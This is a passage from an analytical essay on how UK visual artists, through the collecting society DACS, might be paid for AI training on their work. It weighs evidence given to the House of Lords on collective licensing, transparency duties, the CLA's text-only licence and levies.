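Lost commissions matter when a court or parliament decides whether to excuse the copying. Newton-Rex told the peers that the American judge who ruled for Meta had still expected AI models to compete with the people whose work they were trained on, and had found it hard to see how that could be fair use. On this view, the wrong is the copying, and competition can defeat a developer's excuse for it. DACS therefore has good reason to collect better evidence of lost work.

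### Payment for past use

According to Ware, DACS and its three partners complained in a joint statement in October 2025 that AI companies were using artists' work to undercut those artists. They asked for disclosure, fair licences and retrospective settlements. A settlement would meet Selhi's demand for payment but not her demand for consent, because it would come too late for artists to refuse.

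Artists would first have to know that a company had used their work. The government cites a collecting society's survey in which only 22% of artists had identified such use and 63% were unsure. Without disclosure, most artists could not show they were owed a settlement.

AI companies sometimes pay for works they have already used. Newton-Rex told the peers that Anthropic had settled an American case for $1.5 billion, but he attributed the settlement to the company's use of pirate libraries. The settlement is therefore a weak precedent for pictures that a developer scraped from open websites.

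In the photographers' survey of January 2026, 98.4% wanted compensation for past infringement, but 89.9% were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning. In 2023, DACS had found that 84% of a wider group of artists favoured paid licensing. Photographers may have become less willing to license their work since then, or they may always have been less willing than other artists. Either way, Selhi can't assume that people who want payment for past training will agree to more of it.

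Selhi thinks artists have problems besides AI. She quoted the £12,500 figure to the peers to point out that talks with government about AI had "taken up a lot of oxygen" while artists also lacked studio space and support as freelancers. TBR's findings, which predate image generators, support her point. Some 80% of artists named a lack of financial return as a barrier to a successful career, and 62% named a lack of time. Rent was typically the largest monthly expense for artists who rented a studio, and 68% of all the artists had another job.

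## How collective licensing would work and what it needs

### Content deals and copyright licences

AI companies pay for some of the material they use. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) reports that the research centre CREATe had recorded 120 agreements worldwide between AI developers and rights holders by December 2025. Selhi warned the committee against treating such agreements as evidence that artists were getting paid. She sees the ones with image banks and publishers as content deals for files and metadata (information such as a picture's caption and credit), not copyright licences.

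After its agreement with Perplexity, Getty signed another with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, calls it a display agreement. The term suggests that OpenAI is paying to show Getty's pictures to its users, which is different from training an image generator on them.

Selhi distinguishes a little too sharply between display agreements and licences. A company that shows photographs to the public generally needs copyright permission as well as the files, so a display agreement probably includes a licence of some kind. Getty's photographers may also get a share of the money, depending on their contracts. But she is right that readers can't tell from the announcement of a deal whether the company paid for training or whether any money reached the people who made the pictures. In their joint statement of October 2025, which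 the Association of Photographers (AOP) published, DACS and its partners said that visual rights holders had gained no value from existing deals, but they gave no figures.

Google's evidence to the peers supports her distinction. Roxanne Carter, who works on its intellectual property policy, said that Google did not believe it should license content freely available on the open web, but that a market was developing for archives and specialised datasets. So Google may pay for access to material it can't otherwise get, but it doesn't want to pay for permission to use what it can already reach. This is a problem for DACS, which has little to sell except permission because it doesn't store artists' pictures, apart from its bank of 200,000 images.

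### How the money would reach an artist

A collective licence starts with a mandate, in which an artist authorises a society to license her work for certain uses. An artist who lets DACS collect her photocopying money hasn't agreed to AI training, so that would need a separate mandate. The Society of Authors told the Lords committee that some authors had ended up in AI licensing agreements without knowing who was using their books.

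The society then negotiates one fee with the developer for all the works it represents. There is no standard price. Newton-Rex told the peers that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each, and that Stability AI, when he worked there, had licensed 800,000 songs for a share of its revenue.

Next, the developer reports which works it has used. The society deducts its costs and divides the remaining money among the artists. The society is governed by its members and regulated by the Intellectual Property Office, a government agency. DACS already distributes money from photocopying licences in roughly this way. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which DACS owns jointly with three other societies, sells the licences and passes the artists' share to DACS.

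### Direct and blanket licences

Selhi proposes two kinds of licence for AI. A direct licence would suit fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of works. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that DACS already licenses artists' work exclusively to fashion companies and other brands. A fashion house might like the look of a young British artist's work and license her whole collection, and an AI company could do the same.

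With a direct licence, it is clear whose work the company is using, and the artist can refuse or ask for a high price. But fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and the artist's licence doesn't cover the pictures that someone else used to train it. A fashion house could pay an artist properly and still build on a model whose developer had paid none of the artists whose work it used.

Selhi proposes blanket licences for large models that train on many artists' work. These matter most to artists whom no brand will approach. A photographer whose 400 pictures of kitchens helped a model learn what a kitchen looks like is unlikely to get a fine-tuning deal, but she could get a share of a blanket fee.

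In a hypothetical example, a developer pays DACS £10 million for a blanket licence and DACS keeps 15% for its costs, leaving £8.5 million for artists. Each artist's share depends on what DACS knows about the developer's use of their work.

| What DACS knows | How it divides the £8.5 million | What an artist gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which works the developer used | Equally among all 150,000 artists | About £57 |
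| The developer used works by 15,000 artists | Equally among those 15,000 | About £567 |
| The developer used 850,000 of their pictures | £10 a picture | £30 for three pictures, £5,000 for 500 |

For someone who earns £12,500 a year, £57 is less than 0.5% of income, while £567 is about 4.5%. The first method also pays 135,000 people whose work the developer never used, which leaves less for the people whose work it used.

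DACS would need the same records to judge whether £10 million was a fair price. If the developer had copied 85 million pictures instead of 850,000, the artists' share would fall from £10 a picture to 10p. This is why Selhi calls transparency a condition of licensing.

She overstates the point slightly, because a collecting society can divide money equally or by sampling if it accepts that some money will go to the wrong people. If DACS supplied the pictures itself, it would also know which ones the developer had received, so it needs disclosure most when the developer got the pictures elsewhere.

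### What DACS wants developers to disclose

In April 2025 DACS, the picture-licensing society PICSEL and the think tank Convocation Research and Design Labs published a ten-point model for transparency. As the Lords committee summarises it, developers would publish:

1. the sources and owners of each dataset, with web addresses for public sources
2. details of each work, such as image size, metadata and labels
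3. the dates when they collected the data
4. the location of the dataset
5. their legal basis for using each dataset
6. the share of training or fine-tuning that came from each source
7. the region where they trained the model
8. their measures for complying with UK copyright law, including any opt-outs
9. any outside suppliers of data
10. the automated tools that collected the material, such as web crawlers

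Selhi told the peers that much of this was information DACS would get from any other licensee. That is most plausible for details of the works and their sources, which DACS would need in order to set and distribute a fee. Some of the other points would be more useful in court. Getty, for example, would have learned from the seventh point where Stability AI trained its model. A developer willing to help DACS calculate a fee might still refuse to give it evidence for a lawsuit.

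Technology companies object to the cost of such detailed disclosure. Carter told the committee that listing every web address would amount to summarising the internet, and the Startup Coalition said startups couldn't do it. Newton-Rex replied that developers keep these records anyway, because they will want to train another model later. His argument is especially good for image generators, because LAION's list of addresses existed before its collection of pictures. Some technology companies partly agree with him. The trade body techUK reported that a minority of its members thought well-designed rules based on existing practice might not cost too much.

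But a web address doesn't identify the owner of a picture. The address of a book cover may lead to a bookshop's website that doesn't mention the illustrator. Britain has no copyright register, and Google complained to the committee about the poor quality of ownership data. Someone would have to match the pictures to the artists. If DACS did it, the cost would probably come out of the artists' money, a point neither Selhi nor Newton-Rex mentioned.

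When Viscount Colville of Culross, a member of the committee, pressed Selhi on the cost of disclosure, she said it was also disproportionate for developers to build models on creative work and pay nothing for it. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't lower the cost. She then said the government could help develop a cheaper version, as long as it still made licensing possible. This is a real concession, though she didn't say which of the ten points she would give up.

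### Who should see the records?

OpenAI told the peers that listing individual works or web addresses would expose trade secrets, and Google warned that the information could help people attack its models. Selhi replied that developers could disclose it to a licensing body under a confidentiality agreement. This seems to be a retreat from the ten-point model, under which developers would publish the information. Confidential disclosure would work with a company that had already decided to buy a licence, but a company that refused to negotiate would have no reason to sign the agreement, so DACS would not get the information.

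Newton-Rex told the Communications and Digital Committee that he disagreed with Selhi only on this point. He thinks disclosure must be public, because most individual rights holders would otherwise lack the information they need to defend their rights. He wants developers to reveal enough about their sources and filters that an outsider could reconstruct the dataset. An illustrator who belonged to no collecting society could then look for her work in it. Under Selhi's arrangement, she would have to rely on an organisation like DACS, which has an interest in being the intermediary.

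The Lords committee suggested a compromise in which developers would make confidential disclosures to a regulator, and rights holders could ask the regulator whether a developer had used their work. A legal requirement to disclose would cover developers who refused to negotiate and help artists who had never joined a collecting society, without making whole datasets public. The committee recommended statutory transparency duties for large developers that should, in principle, apply to every model available in Britain, wherever it was trained. In its March 2026 report, the UK Government agreed that more transparency would help rights holders, but proposed to develop best practice first and left legislation for later.

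### The licence that covers only text

The CLA originally planned to launch a collective licence for AI training in the third quarter of 2025. In December its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told the peers that the licence would come in the next year and cover only text. It would let developers use the text for training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question.

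DACS and PICSEL hadn't joined, although both part-own the CLA. Selhi explained that they first needed to know where developers were getting their images. Unless the societies know whether a drawing came from a publication that the CLA licenses, they can't easily decide whether the CLA's licence should cover it or the developer needs a separate one.

Her explanation fits scraped pictures better than it fits the scheme the CLA has since built. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), another of the CLA's owners, began asking publishers to opt in and supply content for an online store that AI companies could use for a fee. If a publisher supplies an illustrated book, the source of the illustrations is known, so DACS could in principle license them without waiting for new transparency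 rules. It would still need the artists' agreement and a developer that wanted the pictures.

The CLA had by then begun early discussions with AI companies. It now advertises the licence to developers in its *Generative AI Solution for Businesses*, which offers an indemnity against third-party infringement claims but still covers only text. The CLA's main guidance on the scheme for rights holders directs authors and publishers to their own societies and does not mention visual artists. Neither DACS nor PICSEL appears to have launched a collective training licence for images.

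It isn't clear that anyone has bought the text licence either. PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* put known revenue from AI data licensing since 2023 at $3.2 billion, but called collective licensing only "a possible route" and named no customer for it. It listed strong demand for news, academic journals, medical literature, reference works and material in other languages. It did not list visual art, although this was a publishing conference.

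The CLA has another AI licence in use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) explains that, since May 2025, the CLA's new and renewed licences for companies and public bodies have let staff put copyright works into AI prompts at work. That licence doesn't permit anyone to train a model.

### Can licensing cover enough pictures?

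techUK and Microsoft raised different objections about scale, and only Microsoft's counts against Selhi. According to the Lords committee, techUK said one-to-one negotiations between large companies were not scalable, because small developers couldn't meet big publishers' demands and AI companies often overlooked small collections. Collective licensing is meant to solve this problem, and techUK accepted that it might help.

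Microsoft said that high-performing models train on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles, and that nobody actively manages most copyright material, so developers struggle to find the owners. DACS can't provide all the permissions developers need, because it can only license works whose owners have authorised it to do so. Even if each of its 150,000 artists had 1,000 pictures in LAION's dataset, a DACS licence would cover 3% of the 5 billion images. The developer would still need permission for many of the rest.

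An extended collective licence, like the scheme proposed in Australia, would cover the works of more creators. But creators who objected would have to opt out even if they had never joined a collecting society, and Selhi rejects that approach. A developer could instead train on a smaller, fully licensed collection, although the model might be worse. The difficulty of finding the owner of an anonymous snapshot is no reason not to pay the 150,000 artists DACS can already find.

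The Lords committee largely agreed with Selhi. It concluded that collecting societies had an important role in helping individual creators benefit from AI licensing, and asked the government to check whether the societies had enough resources to develop new licences. Much of the praise it heard for collective licensing came from societies and other creative industry bodies, but techUK's partial agreement makes the conclusion more convincing.

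The committee also thought Britain's best opportunity might lie in specialised, fine-tuned models, since most large models are trained abroad. Such models suit Selhi's direct licences better than her blanket ones. But small AI companies may not find creators as willing to license as she suggests. The Startup Coalition told the committee that some smaller rights holders had turned down startups to hold out for deals with bigger companies.

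The UK Government's attendance list shows that DACS took part in the government's working group on licensing on 4 December 2025, two days after Selhi gave evidence. Many in the creative industries had asked ministers to leave the licensing market alone but to introduce transparency rules to help it work. In March 2026 the government decided not to intervene in the market, but it did not introduce the transparency rules.

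### Payment without permission

In her 2024 article, Selhi complained that Britain had historically rejected the blanket licences and levies that paid artists in other countries, and she called for legislation to secure fair payment. In December 2025 she told the peers that the government did not need to play a greater role in the licensing market. She may have meant only that ministers should not run a marketplace, since she still wanted them to require transparency. But a levy needs legislation, so ministers can't introduce one and also leave payment entirely to the market.

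Her article also mentions blanket licences and levies together, although they treat consent very differently.

| Arrangement | Can the artist refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | Yes | The artist or her agent, with the developer |
| Voluntary blanket licence | Yes, by withholding her work from the scheme | The society and the developer |
| Extended collective licence | Only by opting out | The society and the developer |
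| Statutory licence | No | The law, or a process it lays down |
| Levy | No | The law, or a process it lays down |

A voluntary blanket licence meets Selhi's demand for consent if artists know that their mandate covers AI training. Neither a statutory licence nor a levy meets it, however much the levy pays.

According to the IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licensing framework called "One Nation, One License, One Payment" in December 2025, after rejecting exceptions that would let developers pay nothing. The University of Southampton's *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* recommends making a compulsory licence, disclosure of training data and audits conditions of taking part in the British AI market. This would provide the payment and transparency Selhi wants, but artists could not refuse to license their work.

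DACS already runs a scheme, the Artist's Resale Right, that pays artists a royalty when a gallery or auction house resells their work, though they can't stop the sale. Selhi reminded the peers that Parliament had introduced the right in 2006 without changing the main copyright act. It isn't a close precedent for AI training, because somebody chose to sell the work in the first place, whereas a photographer whose pictures a crawler copied from her website made no such choice.

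Selhi could reconcile her two demands by asking for permission before future training and a levy for past training. DACS's call for retrospective settlements suggests this approach, but she hasn't set it out. One risk is that developers would have less reason to ask permission for new work if they expected Parliament to keep resolving past use with a levy.

The Lords committee asked the government to explore another option, a right to fair payment that creators could not sign away. Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society had proposed it because film directors and performers often have to transfer their rights to producers. An illustrator who had sold her copyright to a client could benefit too, since the client might otherwise license her drawings to an AI company and keep the whole fee. Parliament could add this right to a system that requires permission, so it fits Selhi's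 position better than a levy. But it wouldn't restore the illustrator's power to refuse, because the client would still own the copyright.

Some artists would choose payment and others would choose control. If no developer asks a photographer for a licence, her right to refuse earns her nothing, and she might prefer a levy that paid her £57. But a painter who doesn't want her work in an image generator at any price would lose her right to refuse under that levy.
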